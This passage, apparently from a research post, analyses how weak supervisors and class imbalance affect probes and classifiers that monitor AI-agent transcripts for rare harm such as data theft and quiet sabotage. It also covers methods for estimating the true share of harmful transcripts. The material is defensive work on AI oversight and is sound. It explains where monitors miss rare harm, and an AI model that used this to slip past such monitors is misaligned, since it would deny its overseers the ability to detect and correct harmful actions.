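One possible explanation is that what matters is the share of solutions the model represents as correct, rather than the share that are correct. Suppose the model represents 30% of incorrect solutions and 95% of correct ones as correct. If π is the share represented as correct, the variation available to the probe is π(1 − π). This would be 0.21 for a training set of only incorrect solutions, close to the 0.23 for a balanced set, but only 0.05 for a set of only correct solutions.

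Another possible explanation is that incorrect solutions vary more in quality than correct ones. Some contain a single arithmetic error while others make no sense, and a probe that learned to tell these apart might also separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. Both explanations are untested. A first check would be to train a probe on true labels and compare the spread of its scores on incorrect and correct solutions. If the first explanation is right, and a model rates many harmless transcripts as suspicious, the balance reflected in its ratings could be quite different from a 1% prevalence of harm.

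The maths result is good evidence that imbalance does not always ruin these methods. It is less reassuring about rare harm, because the command sequences are closer to that case and the methods showed no such robustness on them.

### What the scores leave out

Canavan and colleagues measured only ranking, so the threshold error in the transcript example would not have appeared in their results. They also used true labels to choose the sign that gave each unsupervised probe the higher AUROC. If a probe had learned an unrelated feature, any correlation between that feature and the truth therefore raised its score, even a correlation in the wrong direction. And they chose which layer to probe by its CCS performance on the original, balanced maths data. All of these choices would tend to make unsupervised probes look better than they would be for someone without labels.

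One argument for concentrating on ranking is that developers rarely trust a classifier's stated probabilities anyway, as a commenter argued under *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, the forum post that announced ICM. They choose a threshold by measuring how many false alarms it produces, then check how much bad behaviour it still catches. When harm is rare, measuring false alarms is relatively easy because almost any random transcript is harmless. Measuring how much bad behaviour is caught requires examples of harm, and so does choosing the sign.

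The study did not test any weak-to-strong confidence loss or any method that fine-tunes the whole model, so its results do not show how the auxiliary confidence loss behaves at a prevalence of 1%. Weak labels, even bad ones, would at least settle the sign and give some information about which feature to look for. Canavan and colleagues suggested using rough labels to rebalance the training data, but did not try it.

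Experiments with labels suggest that imbalance itself is not the obstacle. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positive examples. They added either an equal number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best probes, the larger, unbalanced sets raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gain almost vanished.

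These probes are trained with correct labels that identify the rare class, so the extra negatives only help to describe the common one. For several of the probe types, Tyagi and Heimersheim also weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally, which kept the negatives from dominating. CCS has to find the two classes from variation in the data, which extra negatives dilute. The advantage of the unbalanced sets was less clear on text messages, which the spam probes had not seen in training. With one to ten positives, AUROC rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by about three percentage points.

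## When a wrong share moves the threshold and when it changes what is learned

Bayes' rule shows when a wrong share of positives only misplaces the student's threshold. In other cases, the student learns to detect different features, and changing the threshold cannot correct this.

### A constant in the log-odds

Suppose someone trains the student on correct labels, using all 100 harmful transcripts and a random 100 of the harmless ones. The assumed share q is one half, while the prevalence π is still 1%. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a transcript is harmful are its likelihood ratio (how much more often such a transcript occurs among harmful ones than among harmless ones) times the prior odds. In logarithms:

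log-odds = ln(likelihood ratio) + ln(prior odds)

Random sampling does not change the likelihood ratios, because each class still looks the same inside. It changes only the prior odds, from π/(1 − π) to q/(1 − q), so every log-odds is too high by

ln[ q(1 − π) / (π(1 − q)) ]

With q = 0.5 and π = 0.01, this is ln 99, or about 4.6. Adding the same number to every transcript's log-odds doesn't change the transcripts' order, so the AUROC stays at 0.92. Anyone who knows π can subtract the constant. For a transcript with a suspicion score of 2, subtracting it turns the student's 88% (log-odds 2) into the correct 6.9% (log-odds −2.6).

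Without the correction, a student that flags everything above 50% would flag 84 harmful transcripts and about 1,570 harmless ones. With the correction, it would flag 10 harmful ones and 5 harmless ones. A developer might prefer a threshold in between, but only the corrected probabilities can be used to estimate how many harmful transcripts each threshold would miss and how many harmless ones it would flag.

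The argument depends on the assumption that the student can learn the true log-odds. A model too simple for that can only approximate them, and the best approximation on evenly split data may differ from the best one when one class makes up 1% of the data.

### Random label errors and the half-batch threshold

Weak labels add a different kind of error. Suppose the supervisor's mistakes are random within each class, at the rates in the running example. If p(x) is the true probability of harm, a student that fits the labels predicts

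f(x) = 0.05 + 0.65 · p(x)

This still rises with p(x), so the ranking is unchanged. But the error is no longer a constant in the log-odds, and the correction is to subtract 0.05 and divide by 0.65.

The auxiliary confidence loss is harder to correct. Take a favourable case, in which the student already ranks the transcripts correctly and fits its blended targets exactly. With α = 0.75 and a threshold at the median, its prediction for a transcript in the upper half is

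f(x) = 0.75 + 0.25 · [0.05 + 0.65 · p(x)]

The order is still right, but the whole range from certainly harmless to certainly harmful now fits between 0.76 and 0.93. Subtracting 4.6 from the log-odds does not restore the probabilities:

| Transcript | True probability of harm | Student's prediction | After subtracting 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the median | 0.14% | 76.3% | 3.1% |
| Suspicion score of 2 | 6.9% | 77.4% | 3.3% |

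With enough true labels, a fitted curve could map these predictions back to probabilities. But the predictions for the two transcripts are now only one percentage point apart, and ordinary training noise could easily reverse their order. So in practice, the half-batch threshold could spoil the ranking even when the student starts with a perfect one.

### A quota filled with harmless transcripts

Early in training, the student's ranking may depend partly on features unrelated to harm. Suppose it gives equal weight to the suspicion score and to session length, each with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The method labels a fixed share of transcripts positive, and a simple learner then sets its weight on each feature to the difference between that feature's averages in the two labelled groups. One round of this changes the weights as follows:

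| Prevalence | Share labelled positive | Change in the weight on suspicion, relative to length |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +118% |
| 1% | 50% | +3% |
| 1% | 1% | +17% |

On balanced data, many of the top-ranked transcripts are harmful, so the pseudo-labels push the student strongly towards the right feature. When only 1% of transcripts are harmful, the top-ranked half is about 98% harmless, and the student mostly learns to separate long harmless sessions from short ones. The correct quota helps, although 84 of the 100 transcripts it selects are still harmless.

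This derivation assumes a very simple learner that sees no weak labels, and real weak labels would add a push towards harm. But a similar change has appeared in image models. When Assran and colleagues filled each training batch with only a few classes, the methods that favour equal clusters lost much of their accuracy on ImageNet, but their results on two depth-estimation tasks changed by less than two points. Pictures generated from one model's learned clusters showed specific kinds of object after training on balanced batches, and shapes, poses and textures after training on unbalanced ones. The models had learned different features, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

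### A feature that splits the data more evenly

Suppose half of the sessions use Python and half use JavaScript. A student can satisfy both a confidence term and an equal-share term perfectly by detecting the programming language instead of harm. If the student stops representing harm, its scores no longer rank sessions by harm, and moving the threshold can't fix that.

Assran and colleagues observed this effect when an equal-share assumption made their model discard the digits in the corners of photographs. They trained their models without labels. In weak-to-strong training, the weak supervisor's labels would penalize a split by programming language, so how much of the effect remains is an open empirical question.

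### Errors that cluster in one kind of transcript

The supervisor in the running example raises 495 false alarms. Suppose they all fall among 600 harmless sessions in which the user asked the agent to delete files. The supervisor then flags 82.5% of those sessions, but only 70% of the harmful ones. A student that recognizes both kinds of session and fits the labels faithfully will rank all 600 file-deletion sessions above every harmful one. An investigator reading from the top would read 600 harmless transcripts before reaching a harmful one, although the AUROC could still be as high as 0.94.

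This error involves no assumed share, but a confidence loss can reinforce it because any quota of positive pseudo-labels goes first to the file-deletion sessions.

The finding of Li and Cai that linear students inherit the errors they can represent applies here too. Their theory does not require a supervisor's errors to be independent or to average zero, so it covers errors that depend on the class, although they do not analyse that case separately. It is easy to work out. Write y for the true label. On average, the supervisor's label is 0.05 too high for harmless transcripts and 0.30 too low for harmful ones, which makes its average error

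0.05 − 0.35 · y

That is a constant plus a multiple of the true label. A student that can represent both the constant and the label will inherit this part of the error in full, however much data it is trained on. It can filter out only the random variation in which transcripts the supervisor got wrong. If the supervisor's mistakes cluster in sessions that the student can recognize, the student inherits that pattern too.

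A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a weak guide to its value as a teacher. Among supervisors that Li and Cai constructed, the rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors pointed equally in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. More unlabelled data would not reveal the problem. Li and Cai describe two worlds with identical unlabelled data and identical supervisors, where training on the first supervisor's labels raises squared error by 1 in one world and lowers it by 3 in the other.

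Correct labels can resolve this, but a random sample of them may miss rare cases. In one of Li and Cai's models, the expected loss from a kind of input with share p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, the chance that n random labelled examples include none of that kind. If a type of harm appears in one in 1,000 transcripts, a random sample of 100 labels would miss it 90% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take about 2,300 labels. Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments and leave open how often real supervisors make errors of this kind.

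### How many missed cases a student can correct

Most weak-to-strong results concern overall error, which the rare class barely affects. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead bound the student's error within each class. They require the supervisor's error rate in that class to be above zero and below one half. For harmful transcripts, this condition holds if the supervisor misses 30% of them but not if it misses 60%.

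The condition alone is not enough. Their guarantee also needs "expansion", which means that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text. A student that treats neighbours alike then can't copy the supervisor's mistakes without also getting many correctly labelled examples wrong. In its simplest form, the bound in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* is

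student's error ≤ [2a / (1 − 2a)] · u + d + a · (1 − 3c/2)

Here a is the supervisor's error rate in the class, u is the share of the class on which the student's answer changes between neighbours, d is the student's rate of disagreement with the weak labels, and c measures expansion. With a = 0.3, c = 0.8, d = 0.25 and u = 0, the bound is 0.19, so the student would miss at most 19 of the 100 harmful transcripts, while the supervisor misses 30. The multiplier on u is 1.5 when a is 0.3, rises to 9 when a is 0.45, and grows without limit as a approaches 0.5.

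Prevalence does not appear in the bound, but it affects d. The theorem requires the student to agree fairly well with the weak labels inside the rare class, and ordinary training does little to ensure this. A student that flags nothing disagrees with 70 of the 100 weak labels on harmful transcripts, but those 70 are only 0.7% of all 10,000 labels.

The limit of one half matters less for ranking. Suppose a student recognizes harmful transcripts perfectly but cannot tell which ones the supervisor missed. It will give all of them the same prediction, the supervisor's true-positive rate:

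| | Supervisor misses 30% | Supervisor misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for harmful transcripts | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Prediction for harmless transcripts | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful transcripts found at a threshold of 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmful transcripts found at a threshold of 0.2 | 100 | 100 |

If a supervisor misses 60% of harmful transcripts, a student that follows the majority label calls them all harmless. The student's scores still rank the transcripts perfectly, so a lower threshold recovers every harmful one. If errors are random within each class, this ranking requires only that the supervisor's true-positive rate exceed its false-positive rate. A confidence loss with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would remove this advantage by pushing every score of 0.40 to 0.

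Lang and colleagues used a crude supervisor for film reviews. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pre-trained language model. In one class, the supervisor was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%, in the worst of five runs. In the other, the supervisor was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. A supervisor error rate below one half therefore does not guarantee that the student will correct the errors, and that rate was about the same in the uncorrected class as in the harmful class in the running example. Measured expansion was also lower in the uncorrected class, 0.50 compared with 0.85, as the theory would suggest.

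Two further limits apply to detectors of rare harm. Lang and colleagues proved that their conditions fail if the student can reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, which a large model may be able to do when all its layers are fine-tuned. The conditions can also fail for one type of harm but not another. For example, a supervisor that misses 12 of 80 data thefts and 18 of 20 acts of quiet sabotage misses 30% of the harm overall but 90% of the sabotage.

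Overall scores can hide a failure in the rare class. *A Robust Learning Framework for Deep-Learning-Based Radar Target Detection* (2026) tested a detector on labels with different error rates for targets and for clutter (unwanted echoes). Performance fell sharply when either rate approached one half, but it fell less when the errors were in the target class. The paper links this difference to the smaller number of targets in the training data.

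### Subgroups with different prevalence

Suppose 2,000 of the transcripts come from agents with access to a database and 80 of those are harmful (4%), while only 20 of the other 8,000 are (0.25%). If a method assumes a share of one half within each group, the student's log-odds are too high by 3.2 for the first group and by 6.0 for the second. Subtracting 4.6 from both leaves transcripts from the second group 2.8 too high relative to the first:

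| Transcript with a suspicion score of 2 | True probability of harm | After subtracting 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| With database access | 23.5% | 6.9% |
| Without database access | 1.8% | 6.9% |

The ranking within each group is intact, so someone who knew the groups and their prevalences could fix the student by applying a separate correction to each group. Without that knowledge, the ranking across all transcripts stays wrong.

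This example follows from the same derivation as the single constant. The closest experimental evidence concerns groups within classes. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, by Liu, Dong and Lei, illustrates these groups with pictures of cows and camels. Most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, and the exceptions form the minority group. A cow in a desert still belongs to the cow class, so the minority group's share can change while the share of cows stays the same.

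Liu, Dong and Lei distinguish the minority's share in the teacher's labelled data, η_ℓ, from its share in the data the teacher pseudo-labels for the student, η_u. In their linear regression model, a student with enough pseudo-labelled data always beats its teacher if the two shares are equal. If they differ, the student's error can grow with (η_u − η_ℓ)², and even unlimited pseudo-labelled data may not help.

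In their example, the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data, and the teacher and student represent the groups in unrelated ways. Let m be the squared distance between the groups relative to their spread, and k the number of dimensions in which the teacher represents them. The teacher's mismatch with the test data costs it (0.5 − 0.4)² · m, and the mismatch between the two training sets costs the student (0.1 − 0.4)² · m. The student saves k by ignoring noise in the teacher's group features, so its net gain is proportional to

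k + 0.01m − 0.09m = k − 0.08m

Once m exceeds 12.5k, the student does worse than its teacher.

They tested the theory on four image collections:

| Collection | Task | Misleading feature | Minority share in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Age | Gender | 0.5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Type of object | Background | 0% |
| BG-COCO (their own) | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |

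Five pre-trained image models (ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE) formed ten teacher-student pairs, with some pairs left out for some collections. Only the final classification layer was trained. As the student's data became more balanced, students gained more if the teacher had learned from balanced groups, but less if it had learned from the original, unbalanced groups.

As a remedy, Liu, Dong and Lei retrain the student on the examples it is most confident about, still using the teacher's labels. They replace cross-entropy with a loss that penalizes the student less for confidently disagreeing with the teacher. If the student gives the teacher's label a probability of 1%, the cross-entropy loss is 4.6, while the mildest version of the new loss is 0.99.

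The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three failures all involved the MAE model and an unbalanced teacher paired with a balanced student. The mean relative improvement in average accuracy was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Accuracy in the worst-performing group improved by a mean of 21.1%, 3.8% and 7.7% on the first three datasets; ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group. Selecting confident examples added 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points to average accuracy, and the milder loss added 0.5 to 3.5.

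Applying the remedy to a rare class could do harm. With an unbalanced teacher, it works partly because the confident subset contains fewer minority examples, which brings the student's data closer to the teacher's. In the running example, the same selection would remove most of the harmful transcripts, as confidence cut-offs do.

Other mismatches between datasets also cause problems. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that plain weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data distribution changed. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors while it trains the student, and it beat the alternatives by over 30% on tasks outside the original distribution.

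### Pseudo-labels that feed back into training

A student that trains on its own labels can make an early error permanent. Suppose it recognizes data theft well but gives each quiet act of sabotage a 30% chance of being harmful. Hardening the labels rounds every 30% down to 0. In the next round, the student learns that signs of sabotage indicate harmlessness, and it ranks those transcripts as less likely to be harmful than before. Kim and colleagues' MixMatch experiment shows the first half of this process, the skewed labels, on real images, where pseudo-labels exaggerated the class imbalance sevenfold.

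Theoretical evidence suggests that feedback can preserve a good ranking. *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers* (Takahashi, 2022) analysed a linear classifier that starts from correct labels, then repeatedly labels fresh data and retrains. Each class is a round cloud of points. After many rounds, self-training did almost as well as training on true labels when the classes were balanced, but it fell short when they were unbalanced, even with the best settings.

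Much of the problem was in the threshold. With small, gradual updates, the classifier could find the best direction for separating the clouds, but the bias term b was wrong because the weights grew too large relative to it. Takahashi therefore held the bias at its initial value and moved gradually from soft to hard pseudo-labels. These two changes together nearly closed the gap, even with strong imbalance. The derivation uses a method from statistical physics that lacks a full proof, but its predictions closely matched simulations in which the smaller class made up 40% of the data.

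The result is encouraging for students whose only problem is a misplaced threshold. However, the two clouds differ in only one direction, so the model has no equivalent of session length, programming language or a second type of harm. The initial bias also comes from correct labels, whereas in the running example it would come from the supervisor's inflated rate.

### Imbalance that helps

An experiment from July 2026 seems to contradict the idea that imbalance damages what a model learns. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small Transformers to say whether the sum of five integers is odd or even. The models could also use a shortcut, whether the largest of the five is odd or even. The researchers varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, then tested the models on examples in which it was always wrong. The table shows how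 many of 30 runs reached 100% on that test at some point:

| Shortcut correct in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Their explanation is that the larger model quickly learns the shortcut, so the examples that fit it no longer produce much training signal. The few exceptions then produce 9 to 17 times as much signal as the rest, which can push the model towards the real rule. The smaller model stays with the shortcut. The larger model's improvement can also be temporary. With stronger regularization, 21 of the 30 larger models reached 100% at 90%, but 15 of them later fell below 100%.

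Imbalance here means the share of examples that fit a shortcut, which is separate from the share of odd and even sums. When 50% of examples fit the shortcut, it is useless, so the larger model failed there because it didn't learn the rule rather than because it kept using the shortcut. The experiment therefore offers little support for assuming a wrong class share, but it suggests that a capable model can learn a great deal from a few examples that don't fit the shortcut.

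The exceptions can do so only if their labels are correct, and a weak supervisor may have mislabelled them. The confidence loss also weakens the signal from the ones the supervisor labelled correctly. If the student confidently calls a flagged transcript harmless, the target with α = 0.75 is 0.25 instead of 1, so the upward push is at most a quarter as strong as in ordinary training.

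## Estimating the real share from an imperfect supervisor

A training method that needs the share of positives could use the share the supervisor flags, as the code released by Burns and colleagues does, but in the running example that gives 5.65% when the real share is 1%. Someone who knows how often the supervisor errs can get a better estimate by correcting the flag rate for those errors. When harm is rare, though, the estimate depends heavily on error rates that are hard to measure.

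### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The supervisor's rate mixes correct flags with false alarms. With TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

μ_w = TPR · π + FPR · (1 − π)

Solving for the prevalence gives

π = (μ_w − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

and in the running example

(0.0565 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.0065 / 0.65 = 1%

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if every transcript were harmless. Dividing by the denominator scales up the remainder to account for harmful transcripts the supervisor misses. The formula works only if the supervisor flags harmful transcripts more often than harmless ones.

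Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Researchers now apply it to language-model judges, which grade the output of other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a judge's uncorrected rate overestimates a low real share and underestimates a high one. For the supervisor in the running example, false positives and false negatives cancel out when the real share is 14.3%, and the supervisor overcounts harm when the share is lower.

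### Why the estimate is fragile when harm is rare

The numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a small mistake in the false-positive rate changes the answer a great deal:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 3% | 4.0% |
| 4% | 2.5% |
| 5% (correct) | 1.0% |
| 6% | −0.5% |

Mistakes in the true-positive rate change the estimate much less. Assuming 50% instead of 70% would give an estimate of 1.4%, and assuming 90% would give 0.8%.

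In practice, people estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a collection of examples that have both a correct label and the supervisor's label. Suppose the set has m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful transcripts, and the supervisor has flagged a separate sample of n transcripts. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate, which in this notation is

variance = [ μ_w(1 − μ_w)/n + (1 − π)² · FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + π² · TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ] / (TPR − FPR)²

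The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. Each term contributes separately:

| Source of chance error | Sample size | Standard error it causes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rate | 10,000 transcripts | 0.36 points |
| False-positive rate | 1,000 harmless transcripts | 1.05 points |
| True-positive rate | 50 harmful transcripts | 0.10 points |

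The error from the false-positive rate alone is as large as the prevalence. Together, the three sources of error give a 95% interval from zero to about 3.2%, and about 18% of such studies would produce a negative estimate. Reducing the false-positive error to 0.1 percentage points would require about 110,000 harmless transcripts. Even then, chance variation in 10,000 flags would leave an error of 0.36 points, so the supervisor would also have to read more than 100,000 transcripts.

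Dividing the calibration labels better between the classes reduces the error a little. With 1,000 labels split equally, the calibration error is 1.5 points. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for the best split when the judge's error rates are low. Here, the rule gives about seven harmless transcripts for every harmful one and an error of 1.13 points. The exact optimum for this supervisor is about 47 to one, but it lowers the error only to 1.07 points.

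If experts can label transcripts correctly, it would often be better for them to ignore the supervisor and count the harmful transcripts in a random sample. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 10, and the estimated share would have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. That is less than a third of the error from using the same number of labels to calibrate the supervisor. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 points would take about 9,900 labels instead of 110,000.

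Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using, assuming that it can label unlimited data for free. To meet it at a prevalence of 1%, a supervisor that catches 70% of harm would need a false-positive rate below about 0.3%. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, with a reported catch rate of 83% and false-positive rate of 0.4%, would just qualify. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, met the condition, although the shares there were far from zero. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

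One advantage of calibration labels over a direct count is that they can be reused. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that one calibration set can in principle serve many evaluated models, provided the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. A company that measured its supervisor's false-positive rate on 110,000 harmless transcripts could apply the result every month, as long as the rate stayed the same.

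### Corrected rates from language-model judges

Studies from 2026 found the same fragility with real judges. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge estimated how often language models recommended titles missing from a catalogue. The correction gave plausible rates of 44% to 65% for Amazon's catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

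Many analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did so when it used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a paper were similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly called three of the 94 dissimilar pairs in the calibration set similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Any group in which it called a smaller share of pairs similar therefore got a corrected rate of zero. With only three errors, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero is weak evidence that similar pairs are absent. The study included this uncertainty in its intervals by redrawing both error rates at random in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions.

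A judge that misses most problems has the opposite bias. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents carrying out transactions for customers and detected only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the real share could be anywhere from 29% (with a true-positive rate of 22% and a false-positive rate of 5%) to 56% (with rates of 18% and zero). The paper treats this range as a rough illustration, partly because it measured detection by kind of defect and the reported rate by conversational turn. On one set of conversations the judge flagged nothing at all, so no correction can recover the real share there.

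Bounds on the error rates can help when exact values are unavailable. In the running example, knowing only that the false-positive rate is between 4.5% and 5.5% would put the prevalence between 0.2% and 1.8%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops an estimator of this general kind, constrained maximum likelihood, and uses the Rogan–Gladen formula as one of its baselines.

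Other estimators combine human labels with the judge's output in different ways. Lee and colleagues compare five by what each requires to be the same in the calibration set and the new data. The difference matters when the calibration set has its own class shares, as it usually does for rare harm, because experts collect extra harmful examples on purpose. The estimates below are for the running example, with a calibration set that is half harmful:

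| Estimator | What must stay the same | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rate, uncorrected | Nothing, but false alarms must equal misses | 5.65% |
| Share in the calibration set | The prevalence | 50% |
| Difference estimator | The supervisor's average error | 18% |
| Conditional calibration | The chance that a flagged or an unflagged transcript is harmful | 28% |
| Rogan–Gladen | The true-positive and false-positive rates | 1% |

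The difference estimator adds the average gap between human and supervisor labels to the supervisor's rate, and is the basis of prediction-powered inference, a popular framework. It works well when the calibration set is a random sample of the new data. But with 1,000 random transcripts, its standard error here would be 0.71 points, larger than the 0.31 from counting the human labels alone, because the supervisor's many false alarms add noise.

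A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the supervisor's labels less weight. It starts from the human count and adds λ times the supervisor's flag rate on the new data minus its rate on the calibration set. In the running example, the best λ is about 0.12, which gives a variance only 8% lower than that of the human count alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also looks for estimators that waste less data, and derives how the Rogan–Gladen estimate varies in large samples. When harm is rare, a better estimator can gain little with this supervisor because its flags carry too little information.

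### Black-box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues extended the correction to any number of classes, and called the method black-box shift estimation because it uses only a classifier's outputs. It needs a confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true class that receives each label:

| | Harmful transcripts | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Not flagged | 0.30 | 0.95 |

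Multiplying this matrix by the true class shares gives the shares of each label in the new data:

label shares = C · class shares

If the matrix C has an inverse, the true shares follow:

class shares = C⁻¹ · label shares

With two classes, C has an inverse whenever its determinant is nonzero. Here the determinant is 0.70 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.65. It equals TPR − FPR, which is also the Rogan–Gladen denominator.

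With more classes, the condition can fail in less obvious ways. Suppose the classes are harmless behaviour, data theft and sabotage, and the supervisor gives thefts and sabotage the same mixture of labels. Two columns of the matrix are then identical, so it has no inverse, and the supervisor's labels cannot show how much of the harm is sabotage. If the two columns are only nearly identical, an inverse exists but magnifies chance errors. Lipton and colleagues' bound on the squared error grows with the inverse square of the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, which approaches zero as the columns become alike.

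The method also requires label shift, so that the matrix measured on labelled data still applies to the new data. It needs some labelled examples of every class in the new data, but the predictions do not have to be calibrated or even accurate. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a version of it in 1966.

Under the same assumptions, a change in the supervisor's rate means the prevalence has changed, even if nobody has measured the error rates. This test is weak when harm is rare. If the prevalence doubled from 1% to 2%, the supervisor's rate would rise only from 5.65% to 6.3%. With 10,000 transcripts before and after, that increase would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

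### Maximum likelihood

A confusion matrix uses only the label that each transcript receives, and ignores how confident the classifier was. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed a method in 2002 that uses the predicted probabilities themselves. It finds the class shares that make the new data most likely. For a student trained on data with a share q of positives, the steps are:

1. Set the current estimate p to q.
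2. Multiply each transcript's predicted odds of harm by p/(1 − p), divide them by q/(1 − q), and convert the results back to probabilities.
3. Average these probabilities over all the new transcripts, and make the average the new p.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until p stops changing.

Suppose the student learned from correct labels on balanced data, so that q is one half, and now reads the 10,000 transcripts of the running example:

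| Rounds completed | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 1.7% |
| 20 | 1.1% |

The estimate converges to the true 1%, apart from chance error. The loop averages probabilities, whereas the three rounds of self-labelling that ended with no positives counted hard labels. Convergence is slow when the class is rare, and stopping after four rounds would give a prevalence estimate five times too high.

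The method relies on calibration because it treats each predicted probability as a correct measure of the evidence. If a student is so overconfident that it predicts only 0 or 1, step 2 cannot change its predictions, and the estimate is the share of transcripts it labels harmful, which is 16.5% here. Milder calibration errors also distort the estimate. A student that outputs only which side of the midpoint each score falls on is right 84% of the time on balanced data, but if it assigns 90% confidence to those answers, the estimated prevalence is 8.2%.

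Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) tested how much calibration helps in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*. They trained image classifiers on standard datasets, calibrated them on held-out labelled images, and estimated the class shares in test sets where they had changed those shares at random. Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number. Their bias-corrected version also adds a constant for each class. With two classes, it multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another.

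The table gives the median squared error, in thousandths, of the estimated ratio of each class's new share to its old one. The results are for CIFAR-10 under the most severe shift tested, with 8,000 labelled and 8,000 unlabelled images. The last column shows a regularized version of black-box estimation, which penalizes large shifts.

| Calibration | Maximum likelihood | Black-box estimation | Regularized version |
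|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Temperature scaling | 6.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Bias-corrected | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |

Each class made up about a tenth of the original data, so by these figures maximum likelihood typically misestimated a class's share by about 0.9 percentage points without calibration and 0.15 points with bias correction. Temperature scaling barely helped because it cannot remove a systematic tendency to overpredict some classes.

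Results were similar on photographs of the retina, with far fewer images. Alexandari and colleagues raised the share of healthy eyes from 73% to 90%, and with 1,500 images bias-corrected calibration reduced the error of maximum likelihood from 0.057 to 0.010, compared with 0.014 for black-box estimation. But on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the regularized estimator did better under mild shifts with the largest samples. In the test closest to the case of rare harm, Alexandari and colleagues reduced one handwritten digit to 1% of the data, and the calibrated methods performed almost equally. That score averages over ten digits, however, so it is a poor measure of the error on the rare one.

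They also proved that the likelihood has no false peaks where the algorithm could get stuck, but the algorithm can still converge to a biased answer if q is wrong. Alexandari and colleagues recommend taking q from the student's average prediction on held-out source data, because the algorithm then estimates no change when there has been none. Taking q from the label counts in that data gave poor results with weaker calibration methods. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, found the opposite in their experiments, so the better choice may depend on the classifier.

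### How the two families are related

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) showed that black-box estimation and maximum likelihood follow the same procedure. Each method summarizes every example, measures how the summaries are distributed within each class of the labelled data, and looks for the class shares that reproduce the distribution of summaries in the new data. Black-box estimation uses the predicted label as the summary, while maximum likelihood uses the whole predicted probability.

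"A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation" proves that maximum likelihood finds the true class shares, given enough data, if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix, computed from predicted probabilities, has an inverse. With finite data, the paper's bound on the estimate's error has one part from the limited sample and one from miscalibration. More unlabelled transcripts reduce only the first.

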